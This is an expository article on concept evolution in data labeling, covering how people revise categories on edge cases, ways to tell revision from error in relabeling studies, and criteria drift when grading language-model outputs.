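# How people's concepts change when they label unforeseen edge cases

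## What is concept evolution in labeling?

Concept evolution is change in a person's idea of a category as they label examples. It matters in machine learning because many systems learn categories from people's labels. For example, someone marks emails as spam or not spam, and a program fits a rule to those labels. If the person's idea of spam shifts partway through, the early and late labels follow different rules, but the program has to fit one rule to both.

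Suppose a woman is sorting pictures into two piles, "cat" and "not cat". The first few dozen, such as tabbies and dogs, are easy. Then she gets a picture of a lion. A zoologist would call it a cat, but someone who wanted pictures of cats would be surprised to get it. She had not noticed that "cat" has these two meanings, because nearly every earlier picture belonged in the same pile under both. She decides that she means house cats and puts the lion in "not cat". But she had already put a Scottish wildcat in "cat" because it looked like a large tabby, and by her new definition it belongs in "not cat".

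A cartoon cat comes next. It doesn't depict a real animal, but anyone asked what it shows would say "a cat", so she puts it in "cat". The next picture is a photograph of a bedroom with a cat poster on the wall. If a drawn cat counts, a printed photograph of a real one should count at least as much, but she doesn't want to include this picture. She could require that the picture show an actual animal, but that would exclude the cartoon too. Or she could require that the cat be the main subject, which would keep the cartoon and exclude the poster, but would also remove an earlier picture in which a cat crosses the far corner of a garden.

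*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk from Microsoft Research's machine teaching group, makes a similar point about ordinary labeling tools, using lions and a cat poster as examples. The tool in the slides has two piles and a running count for each. After seven pictures, it shows four cats and three non-cats, but it doesn't record why the labeler put each picture in its pile.

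The woman's *concept* is the category she has in mind when she decides whether a picture belongs. A *label* is her recorded decision about one picture, and the *boundary* separates pictures that belong to the concept from those that don't. The lion, the cartoon and the poster are *edge cases*, items that her present understanding of the concept does not clearly settle. Whether something is an edge case depends on the person and the moment. A zoologist sorting by biological family would label the lion without hesitating, and the woman will too an hour from now if she remembers her decision.

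### The fixed-concept assumption

In *active learning*, the program chooses which picture a person labels next, whereas the pictures so far have arrived in no special order. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual cycle. The program starts with a small set of labeled items and a large pool of unlabeled ones. It fits a model to the labeled set, picks the unlabeled item whose label looks most useful, and sends a person a *query*, or request to label it. It then adds the answer to the labeled set, fits the model again and picks the next item.

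A common way of picking is uncertainty sampling, which selects the item that the model is least sure how to label. With two categories, that is the item *x* for which

|P(cat | *x*) − 0.5|

is smallest, where P(cat | *x*) is the model's estimated probability that *x* is a cat. The savings can be large. Settles generated 400 points from two overlapping clouds, 200 from each, and trained a simple classifier to tell the clouds apart. With 30 labeled points drawn at random it classified 70% of the remaining points correctly; with 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling it reached 90%. On real text, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, the figures after 30 queries were 73% and 81%.

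The artificial points also show the assumption underneath the method. Each point came from one cloud or the other, so its label existed before the program asked for it, and a query only uncovered it. Active learning carries this picture over to people. The literature calls the person an "oracle", and in symbols the oracle holds a function *c* that assigns "cat" or "not cat" to every possible picture. The answer to query number *i* is then

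*y*ᵢ = *c*(*x*ᵢ).

The function *c* has no time index, so the wildcat should get the same answer whether the program presents it before or after the lion.

Researchers have long known that people make mistakes, and many have dropped the requirement that the oracle always answers correctly, but they have mostly kept the fixed *c*. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, paid online workers to sort 3,000 texts from each of three standard collections. On average, the workers chose the class already attached to the text for 74% of news articles, 79% of consumer complaints and 56.5% of film plots, where the classes were genres such as drama and comedy. These scores fall both when a worker misreads a plot and when a worker has a different idea of what makes a drama, so they can't be used to tell the two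 apart. Workers could also enter a zero when they were unsure, and the experiments discarded those items. That makes sense if an unsure worker merely lacks information, but it loses useful data if the worker is still deciding what the category is.

Language models have changed how active learning is done more than they have changed this assumption. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model selects the items to label, writes new ones, or supplies the labels instead of a person. These systems still aim for the best possible model within a fixed labeling budget, and the survey treats inconsistency among human labelers as a source of label noise.

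Uncertainty sampling makes the assumption especially hard to defend. An early model may be uncertain about images the woman would label at once, such as a tabby photographed from behind. As the model improves, its boundary moves closer to hers, and more of its queries are likely to be about lions and posters. Settles describes an extreme case from 1992, in which Baum and Lang had a learning algorithm generate images of handwritten characters and asked people to identify them. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognizable symbol, so there was no right answer. *Mocha*, a labeling tool, is meant to make such questions useful to the user. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes an invented scenario in which a user called Alice refines her own understanding of a label by judging items at the model's boundary.

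### The term and its adoption

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution", in the sense used here, in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. They define it as "the changing nature of a person's underlying concept", meaning the person's abstract notion of the class they are labeling for. They warn that it can make labels inconsistent and so harm the model trained on them, and they propose an interface in which people group unclear items as they label. Experts also label inconsistently. According to Amershi, nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 82% of the time on average.

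In the notation above, concept evolution puts the missing index on the function:

*y*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

where the next version, *c*ᵢ₊₁, may depend on the item the person has just seen. The definition covers two events that feel quite different to the labeler. When the woman rules on the lion, she fills a gap. When she then moves the wildcat, she reverses a decision that had seemed settled, and only this reversal leaves a contradiction in the data.

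Three years later, in *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) proposed a discipline focused on the person who teaches a system rather than the algorithm that learns. Concept evolution is their opening example of a problem that ordinary machine learning neglects because it "assumes that the target concept is fixed". They write that the concept changes because people discover rare kinds of item that belong in the category and because people change their minds.

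Their example is a classifier for web pages about gardening. The teacher first labels the pages of botanical gardens as gardening and later decides that they are not. With plain yes-or-no labels, the teacher must find and relabel every such page. If the teacher had made "botanical garden" a sub-concept at the outset, one change would relabel all the pages together. This works well when the teacher changes their mind about a group they have already singled out. It helps less with the lion, which nobody had singled out before it appeared. For such cases, Simard and colleagues suggest an "Undecided" label, which lets the teacher put off a decision while the concept is still taking shape.

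Simard and colleagues formally define a concept as a mapping from any example to a label value, so a concept already assigns a label to every item, including items the teacher has never seen. They add that teachers do not know what program runs in their heads when they label; if teachers knew, they could write it down and would not need machine learning. A teacher who changes a label might therefore be discovering more of an existing program or replacing it with another. The paper does not say which, and as a position paper it does not measure how often either happens.

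More recent tools are designed for unfinished concepts. *Agile Deliberation* (2025), which deals with subjective image categories, includes a language-model prompt that describes the concept's owner as still working on the definition.

### Concept drift, new classes and slips of attention

*Concept drift* is change over time in the data or in the relation that a model has to predict, whatever its cause. For example, spam senders change their wording to get past filters, so last year's filter misses this year's messages, even though the recipient's idea of spam has not changed. In concept evolution, the labeler's idea changes, which can happen even when the data stay the same. Both produce a run of labels that the old model gets wrong, so a learning algorithm may not be able to distinguish them. However, drift in spam leaves last year's labels correct for last year's emails, whereas the wildcat's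 label is wrong by the woman's present standard and needs changing.

Some work on drift does allow the target concept itself to change. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), a learning theory paper, the correct rule can change from one time step to the next, and one step of the proofs bounds how many older labels the newest rule contradicts. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) is closer to the cat example. Suppose a bank flags transactions above 5,000 as suspicious and then lowers the threshold to 3,000. A stored transaction of 4,000 now has the wrong label, though the transaction itself hasn't changed. Transactions of 2,000 and 6,000 keep their labels. Since both versions of the rule are written down, a program can work out which records to relabel. The woman has no written rule, so no comparable calculation will find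 the pictures whose labels are in doubt after her decision about the lion.

Terminology varies across fields. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology site, uses "concept drift" for changes in what counts as a relevant document during a lawsuit. It attributes these changes both to applying an abstract idea of relevance to particular documents and to outside events such as new evidence and court orders. Only the changes that come from working through the documents are concept evolution as Kulesza and colleagues use the term.

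More confusingly, researchers who study data streams use "concept evolution" for the appearance of a class the model wasn't trained to recognize. For example, a program that sorts network traffic into known types of attack may encounter a new type. In the picture-sorting case, this would be like rabbits appearing when the sorter has piles only for cats and dogs. The sorter needs a third pile, but the idea of a cat has not changed. The lion doesn't require a new pile, because "cat" and "not cat" already cover every picture, but the labeler has to decide where the boundary between them is.

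Slips of attention are harder to tell apart from concept evolution because they leave the same record: the same picture labeled "cat" on one occasion and "not cat" on the other. When asked about it, a person who clicked the wrong button corrects only that label, while a person whose concept has changed defends the new label and may want to relabel other pictures to match. Active learning can cause slips. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot that kept asking questions. The participants found the questions annoying, and some reported that they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching.

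Taking the majority answer from several people is a reasonable way to correct slips, since different people tend to slip on different items, but it works poorly when the category is unsettled. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) points out that crowd workers with incomplete guidelines interpret a concept differently, and that screening out careless workers does not solve this. That paper concerns disagreement between people, while concept evolution occurs within one person, but in both cases a careful labeler can produce a label that looks like an error.

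In research on grading language model outputs, concept evolution is also called *criteria drift*. The term comes from the paper on EvalGen, a tool for building automatic graders that match a user's judgment. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also revise those criteria as they grade. For example, someone checking summaries for accuracy may find one that is accurate but reveals a patient's name. They fail it, add privacy to their criteria, and now have reason to recheck the summaries they already passed.

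## How often do people change their labels, and how much of that is error?

The simplest way to find out whether someone's labels change is to have them label the same items twice, as Kulesza and colleagues did with their nine machine learning experts. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the items the same label both times (Amershi's more exact figure), with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the average expert changed about 37 of the 200 labels.

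Someone could also score 81.7% by clicking carelessly, even if their idea of the category stayed the same. So the researchers used a chi-square test of symmetry to check whether each expert changed labels more often in one direction than the other. The asymmetry was statistically significant for six of the nine experts.

### What the symmetry test can detect

With two labels, "in" and "out", the test needs only two counts. If *b* items moved from in to out and *c* items moved from out to in, the statistic is

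(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose an expert changes 37 of 200 labels, 28 from in to out and 9 from out to in. The statistic is (28 − 9)²/37 = 9.8. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a value above 3.84 would occur only about one time in twenty, so 9.8 is strong evidence of a shift toward a narrower concept. If the 37 changes had split 19 and 18, self-consistency would still be 81.5%, but the statistic would be 0.03, which is no evidence of a shift.

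Random errors should change labels from "in" to "out" about as often as from "out" to "in". Suppose a person's concept is fixed and they mislabel a fraction *e* of the items in each session. For an item that belongs in the category, the chance of labeling it "in" and then "out" is (1 − *e*) × *e*, which equals the chance of the reverse, *e* × (1 − *e*). The two chances are also equal for an item so unclear that the person labels it almost at random each time. If the nine experts had changed labels only because of unclear items and errors made at a constant rate, fewer than one of them, on average, would have shown an imbalance that passed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

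But people aren't equally careful every day. Suppose 150 of the 200 pages belong in the category and the expert labels every page correctly the first time. Four weeks later the expert is tired and mislabels 18.5% of each kind of page. About 28 pages then move from in to out and about 9 from out to in, because there were more "in" pages to get wrong. These are the same counts as in the first example, even though the concept hasn't changed. A significant result therefore shows that something differed between the sessions, but that could be either the concept or how careful the expert was.

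The test can also miss a real change. Suppose the woman sorting cat pictures decides between sessions that wild cats don't count and that cartoon cats do. If 19 wild cats move out of the category and 18 cartoons move in, the statistic is 0.03 again, although she has changed her concept in two ways. Testing each kind separately gives 19 for the wild cats and 18 for the cartoons. The three experts without a significant result may have changed their minds in this way too. We could check by sorting the changed pages by kind and seeing whether pages of the same kind changed in the same direction. Someone who hasn't seen the labels should choose the kinds, because it is easy to find a pattern in any 37 pages once you know how they were labeled.

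Changes to individual labels can cancel out in the total. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by AI. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and teenagers. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of a technique's original labels remained. Use of "Liking" fell by 25.2%, while use of "Labeling" (the name of one of the techniques) rose by 46.4%. In 15 cases, people replaced "Liking" with "Labeling".

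### What makes labels stable

Self-consistency varies enormously between studies, partly because researchers measure it differently. The annotators in the social influence study had an average self-agreement of 0.442, which sounds far worse than 81.7%. But 0.442 is a value of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a close relative, shows how much this correction matters:

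κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the expert with 81.5% self-consistency, kappa depends on how many of the pages are in the category. If half are, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.63. If only a tenth are, someone who labeled a random tenth of the pages "in" each time would agree with themselves 82% of the time, so the expert's kappa is slightly below zero. It is therefore safer to compare labels within a study than to rank studies by their raw self-consistency rates.

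In the social influence study, people changed their labels least for techniques that a reader can spot from what someone does. They kept about 75% of their labels for "Door-in-the-face" and "Show disappointment", but only 40.8% for "Liking", which depends on a judgment about feeling. People who knew the subject were also more consistent, with self-agreement averaging 0.514 among the psychologists and communication experts and 0.394 among everyone else.

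*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a similar contrast within one reader's work. Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption". Shvets did this three times per myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.73, 0.66 and 0.47 for the three myths, but the labels were much less so, at 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17. Shvets had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes, and the time between readings was the same for boundaries and labels. However, the functions had no definitions, so Shvets had to decide again at each reading what counted as, say, a disruption.

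In two of the myths, the readings went through much the same functions but often began them one step earlier or later. In *Inanna's Descent*, this happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Careless naming would have spread the differences more evenly. However, Shvets designed the test after noticing this pattern, and results from one reader can't show what readers in general do.

At the other extreme, labels almost never changed. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes correcting a program's grammatical analysis of Latin household inventories from medieval Marseille. The inventories are repetitive, and 64 phrases came up again in rounds of work separated by weeks or months. Pizzorno had no record of the earlier decisions. Comparing the repeats word by word gave 286 pairs of decisions, which agreed 99.3% of the time on the part of speech and 100% on which word each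 word depends on. Pizzorno analyzed only two phrases differently. In one of them, he treated *lapidis*, "of stone", once as an adjective and once as a noun.

Pizzorno calls these figures an upper bound, since repeated phrases are the easiest to analyze consistently. The method also raised the figures. Pizzorno followed an established grammatical scheme and had written rules for the difficult constructions, including how to treat materials such as stone. The program also suggested an analysis before Pizzorno saw each sentence, and after the first round it had learned from Pizzorno's own corrections. For a repeated phrase, it may well have suggested the analysis Pizzorno had chosen before. The 99% figure shows that a person can apply a settled rule consistently for months, but this task left little room to revise a concept.

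How often people change their labels also depends on which items they are given. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) chose 50 items from each of four language tasks, all of which earlier labelers had disagreed about. Sixteen online workers labeled them twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer both times in 74.2% of cases. The figure ranged from 69.2% for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral to 80.5% for a task about what words refer to. It would presumably have been higher if more of the items had been easy.

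Measuring consistency by whether ratings stay within one point can hide changed labels. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point, which is reassuring for a scale. But if a researcher later counts 4 and 5 as "similar" and everything else as "not similar", a move from 4 to 3 becomes a changed label.

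### The case for error

None of these figures rules out the possibility that people changed their labels because they were careless, tired or forgetful. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning from Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, that changes in relabeling also reflect carelessness, distraction and a tendency to relax one's standards when tired. Asking for a second round of labels worsens all of these because it makes the job longer.

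Forgetting is harder to classify. Suppose the woman decides in the first session that a cat has to be the main subject of a picture. A month later she has forgotten this rule and settles on a different one. Each label follows from the rule she held at the time, so the change isn't a misclick, but she hasn't learned anything from the pictures either. She might have kept the old rule if someone had reminded her of it.

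Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies that found people became less consistent as the time between labelings grew. The gaps ranged from a week to a month in one study and from minutes to days in the other. A changing concept would produce this result, but so would fading memory, since someone who relabels an item after ten minutes can repeat the answer they remember.

Some evidence suggests that fatigue doesn't explain all of the changes. Participants in the social influence study found the second round more tiring and frustrating, but they were also more certain of their answers, with average certainty rising from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. Markiewicz and colleagues then gave a language model each set of labels as examples and compared its answers with the annotators' labels on the other dialogues. With 30 examples, the model scored 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using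 the earlier ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. If people had been guessing because they were tired, the later labels should have been worse. But the gain is small, and the researchers held a session after the first round to answer questions about the task. Some of the change may therefore come from people learning what the researchers meant by each technique rather than revising their own concepts.

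Abercrombie and colleagues concede that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency they found, but their workers were all inconsistent to a similar degree. The least consistent worker gave the same answer again 67.5% of the time, and the most consistent 81.5%. If a few careless workers had caused the inconsistency, the spread would probably be wider.

The best evidence for error comes from legal document review. In a lawsuit, one side can demand all documents on a subject, and reviewers decide which ones are "responsive", or fall under the request. Reviewers often disagree. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) asked whether they disagree because the category is vague or because they make mistakes. The paper used a research exercise in which law students and contract attorneys made the initial decisions. Participating teams could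 appeal to the senior lawyer who had defined responsiveness for that request, and that lawyer made the final ruling. The senior lawyers overturned 89% of the appealed decisions.

Grossman and Cormack read a sample of the overturned decisions and judged that the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of them and clearly wrong in about 5%. Only about 5% were open to argument, though Grossman and Cormack had expected most of the documents to be borderline. One reviewer, looking for documents about destroying evidence, had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". One of the arguable documents was an email about where to store original guarantees.

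This is a good reason not to assume that disagreement means a concept is subtle. But we can't use it to estimate what share of one person's changed labels are mistakes. Teams had most to gain from appealing decisions they expected to win, so obvious errors may be overrepresented in the sample. The senior lawyer also decided what the category meant and had written guidelines for it, so a reviewer who departed from them was wrong by definition. Someone sorting pictures for their own use doesn't have to follow anyone else's definition.

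The senior lawyers were not perfectly consistent either. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests, and Cormack had checked her rulings and found nine arguable and one wrong. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing her earlier rulings. She repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable, which had not been an option the first time. All three reversals went from responsive to non-responsive. A narrower standard would have that effect, but if each reversal were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go the same way a quarter of the time.

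Agreement rates don't show whether people's labels differ because of error or opinion. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) illustrates this with a game in which eleven people, mostly lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and judged without a ruler which were taller than they were wide. The players gave nine different sets of answers and agreed with one another about as much as document reviewers do. Yet every T had a right answer that a ruler could confirm, and the players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Similarly, a person whose labels are 82% consistent across two occasions might be making errors, as the players did with the T's, or might have reconsidered whether lions fit the concept.

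Some annotation software nevertheless treats changed labels as a sign of unreliability. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that scores people's reliability by combining their agreement with other labelers and with their own earlier labels. A labeler who sees a lion, rethinks the category and relabels the wildcats would score worse on self-agreement than one who never noticed the problem.

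### How to separate error from revision

One option is to have an outsider inspect the items. This worked for Grossman and Cormack, who could check the items against written guidelines. It worked poorly for Abercrombie and colleagues, who had two researchers mark items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. Agreement between the researchers was low to moderate (kappas of 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), and their final verdicts did not predict which items people would label inconsistently.

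The labelers themselves may be better able to judge which labels are errors. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explain each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same people judged whether each explanation made sense, with their own and the others' mixed together and unnamed. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, but 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that none of the people who had chosen it still upheld.

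Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejects it, but one of their examples suggests that only some of these labels are errors. A text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and four labelers had to judge how this bears on the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One answered that the claim follows from the text, but later rejected that answer, as did the other three. This looks like a misreading. Another answered that the text contradicts the claim because it mentions cents and not dollars. That labeler also rejected the answer later, but two of the others thought it made sense. This labeler seems instead to have adopted a stricter idea of contradiction, perhaps after reading the other explanations.

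A better design would include many clear items. If the woman changes 1% of her labels for tabbies and 40% of her labels for lions, careless clicking can't be the main cause. But she could still be choosing at random whenever she sees a lion. To separate reinterpretation over months from ambiguity in the moment, Shvets proposes repeating the task after both a short interval and a long one. The short interval would need to be long enough to keep people from simply recalling their answers.

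A third session would help even more. Consider only the items whose labels changed between sessions one and two, and ask how many keep their new label in session three. Suppose the concept is fixed, and the person labels a given item "in" with the same probability *p* every time. The new label lasts if the sequence is in, out, out or out, in, in. Together these have probability

*p*(1 − *p*)² + *p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*).

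Suppose a person gives an item a particular label with the same probability *p* in every session, independently of the other sessions. The probability that their label changes between the first two sessions is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the probability that it changes and then stays the same in a third session is *p*(1 − *p*). Half of the changes should therefore last, whether the person rarely slips or chooses at random. If the person has changed their concept and keeps to it, nearly all the changes should last. If they were tired in session two, most should disappear, so a third session could help identify a tired expert when the symmetry test could not.

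Shvets's three readings allow a rough version of this check. Shvets labelled about a third of each text with a different function at each reading. A reader who revised the scheme once and then kept to it would have given any passage at most two functions, so at least some of these labels had not settled.

A lasting change could still be a corrected mistake. Someone who was careless only in the first session would fix those errors later, and the fixes would last. To distinguish corrections from revised concepts, the labeler should see both labels for each changed item, without being told which came first, and say which one to keep and why. An answer like "I didn't notice the cat" describes a mistake, while "I've stopped counting wild cats" describes a revision. People can't always give a reason, however. In interviews after the social influence study, annotators had noticed some of their changes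 without fully understanding them.

Even a lasting, well-explained change may not come from labeling edge cases, because a month of ordinary life can also change what someone means by a word. Testing this requires randomly assigning people to two groups. Both would label the same pictures at the start and the end, but only one would label edge cases such as lions, cartoons and posters in between. If that group changed more of its earlier labels, the edge cases would be the likely cause.

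## What kinds of revision do unforeseen cases cause?

Relabeling studies only compare a person's decisions on two occasions. To see what happens when a particular item comes up, researchers have to watch people label. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues did this in the EvalGen study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which introduced the term "criteria drift". They watched nine software professionals think aloud while grading a language model's outputs.

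### The EvalGen study

The participants were trying out EvalGen, a tool that tests whether automatic checks of a language model's outputs are right. It does this by comparing the checks with the user's own grades. A company that uses a language model to write product descriptions, for example, may have thousands of outputs to review, so its developers write automatic checks. A check can be a short program that counts words, or a prompt that asks another language model whether the text is polite.

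In EvalGen, the user starts with a prompt and the outputs it produced. A language model suggests criteria in plain English, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion while the user grades outputs one at a time as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches these grades.

Two numbers describe how well the finished set of checks matches the user. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail at least one check. Shankar and colleagues combine them as

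alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate).

In a trial on 100 product descriptions, which two of the researchers graded, the checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. That gives an alignment of 0.66. The formula treats the grades as correct, so if a user changes their mind about what makes an output good, the alignment changes even though the outputs and checks stay the same.

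The nine participants had all built products with language models. They checked how well a model extracted names from 100 tweets. Its instructions were to extract up to three well-known people or other entities per tweet, write a sentence about each, and not extract hashtags as entities. Participants could change this prompt, and three did. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the outputs, while GPT-4 suggested the criteria and wrote the checks. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the finding is about the participants rather than the models.

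Participants had up to 40 minutes. Most of them needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. Seven began with criteria, and one of these later said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. The other two graded between five and ten outputs before choosing criteria, and one of them found rules this way that weren't in the prompt. Grading first didn't settle the criteria, because people kept refining them as they graded more.

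### Adding criteria and reinterpreting them

Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained something else. After seeing many mixed outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns.

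These two changes affect earlier grades in opposite ways. If an output must meet every criterion to be good, adding a criterion can only turn good outputs into bad ones, so the user needs to recheck only the outputs they passed. Loosening the requirement from "all" criteria to "most" can only turn bad outputs into good ones, so the user needs to recheck only the outputs they failed. The two changes can therefore cancel out in a symmetry test, as the wild cats and cartoons did.

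EvalGen's two buttons didn't record which criterion an output had failed. A user who loosened the proper-noun rule therefore had to look through all the bad outputs to find the ones that now passed. Four participants asked to grade each criterion separately, which would have made this easier.

The hashtag rule caused a different problem. Some outputs listed "#Nike" as an entity, while others took the name from the hashtag and listed "Nike". One participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Of two others, one accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone, and the other wanted nothing from a hashtag at all. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # character, so it matched only the first person's grades.

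Much as in the lion example, "no hashtags" could mean two different rules, and nobody had to choose between them until an output satisfied only one. Choosing one settles a question the rule had left open, whereas changing a criterion from "all" to "most" reverses earlier decisions. Shankar and colleagues count both as criteria drift.

One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This person would score well on a measure of self-consistency, but those two grades reflect a standard the person no longer held. Consistent labels are therefore weak evidence that the labeler's concept has stayed the same.

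The study shows that both kinds of revision happen, but not how often. It doesn't report how many grades people changed, and the count of five is rough because it leaves out the participant who first raised the "Nike" question. All nine participants used GPT-4's suggested criteria at some point, so some may have been correcting wording they hadn't written.

Shankar and colleagues say participants doubted that the checks matched their grades mainly because they were unsure of their own criteria. The ratings don't clearly support this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant a good match, the five people listed as revising their criteria averaged 4.0, and the other four averaged 3.5. With only nine people, the ratings are weak evidence either way.

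### How teachers revise rubrics

Teachers had the same problem before anyone graded language models. Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors often update a rubric (a list of grading rules) as they discover which mistakes are common. *Gradescope* (2017) describes grading software built around a "dynamically evolving rubric" for each question. In four years, instructors at 200 institutions used it to grade over 10 million pages of student work.

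The University of Manchester's *Managing submissions and grading a Gradescope Homework assignment* also warns instructors that editing a rubric item affects every student they have already graded. In UC Davis' *Faculty testimonials on Gradescope* (2020), an instructor describes using this deliberately. If the vast majority of students lose a lot of points for the same mistake, the grading team may reduce the penalty. The software can then recalculate the grades because the graders have already marked which answers contain the mistake. But if they notice a new kind of mistake halfway through, someone has to reread the earlier answers to find it.

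The instructor's standard depends on the class's answers, just as the "most" in the proper-noun rule depended on what GPT-3.5-Turbo produced. But the instructor may have reduced the penalty because they decided the question was confusing, not because they now think the mistake is less serious.

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve lecturers from two universities to think aloud while grading two written assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many ignored the written criteria, and those who used them mostly did so afterward, to refine, check or justify a grade.

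This weakens the EvalGen study's claim that people need criteria to grade outputs, because it shows that they can grade without spelling out their criteria first. It also means a person can rewrite a criterion without changing their concept. The participant who wanted nothing from hashtags may have wanted that all along, and discovered only that "no hashtags" was a poor way to say it.

Earlier grades can help show whether a participant changed their concept or only its wording. If this participant had been failing outputs with "Nike" from the start, only the wording changed. The concept changed if they had noticed the name, passed such outputs anyway, and now wanted to fail them. By this test, the two people who moved from "all" to "most" changed their concept, since both had failed mixed outputs that they now wanted to pass.

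### The overfitting objection

The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized that they didn't mind an occasional common noun, or they may have lowered their standard to suit a mediocre model. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt about criteria drift in general. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples and so does badly on new ones. Criteria that someone writes after reading a few outputs may likewise fit those outputs without reflecting much of what the person wants.

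Their study compared the criteria people wrote before seeing any outputs with their criteria afterward. The participants were five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay users who had received nutrition advice or help with math. Each worked through three scenarios, such as recommending a breakfast cereal or giving a student a hint. For each scenario, they read the prompt and spent about ten minutes writing criteria. They then read three outputs, each from a different language model, and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones. Five language models, including GPT-4o, also wrote criteria in the same two stages.

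People wrote about as many criteria after seeing the outputs as before. They added some of the new ones because they noticed faults in the outputs. For example, a dietitian added "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling" after an output for someone trying to lose weight recommended diets she considered harmful. She had presumably disapproved of these diets before the study, so the output probably reminded her of a standard she already held, which is neither overfitting nor a change of concept.

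Other new criteria described things that the outputs already did well. One output began by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required the verdict to come "right away". The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any outputs, but an average of 1.4 each afterward. Lay users averaged 1.8 formatting criteria before and 1.6 after. The criteria from experts, lay users and language models all became more alike in this stage because they drew on the same features of the same outputs.

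The objection is stronger because the models also turned features of the outputs into requirements, so reading outputs can produce plausible new criteria without anyone finding out what they want from a diet. The models' criteria sometimes conflicted with expert opinion. In one nutrition scenario, a model required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

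Still, a criterion prompted by one output may apply to many others. A dietitian thinking about fiber and sugar may not consider layout until she sees a well-organized answer, but clear layout would help readers of any answer. The study can't show how many of the new criteria are like this, because nobody tried them on fresh outputs. It also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing outputs, so people might have thought of some of the new criteria anyway.

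The usual test for overfitting would work here. Each person would grade outputs from a model they hadn't seen before, without looking at their criteria. The researchers would then check whether the revised criteria predicted those grades better than the original criteria did. If the revised criteria did better only on the outputs that led to the revisions, the objection would be right.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and review outputs later if there is enough money. This is nearly the opposite of the EvalGen participant's advice to look at 20 examples first. Either order can lead people to miss criteria. The dietitian didn't think to exclude the paleo diet until an output recommended it. Before seeing any outputs, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions, such as asking about a person's dietary history.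 Afterward, they added or revised an average of only 0.6, which doesn't necessarily mean they had lost interest in such questions. But people who start from outputs might never think of a question that doesn't appear in any of them.

### Would the criteria settle with more time?

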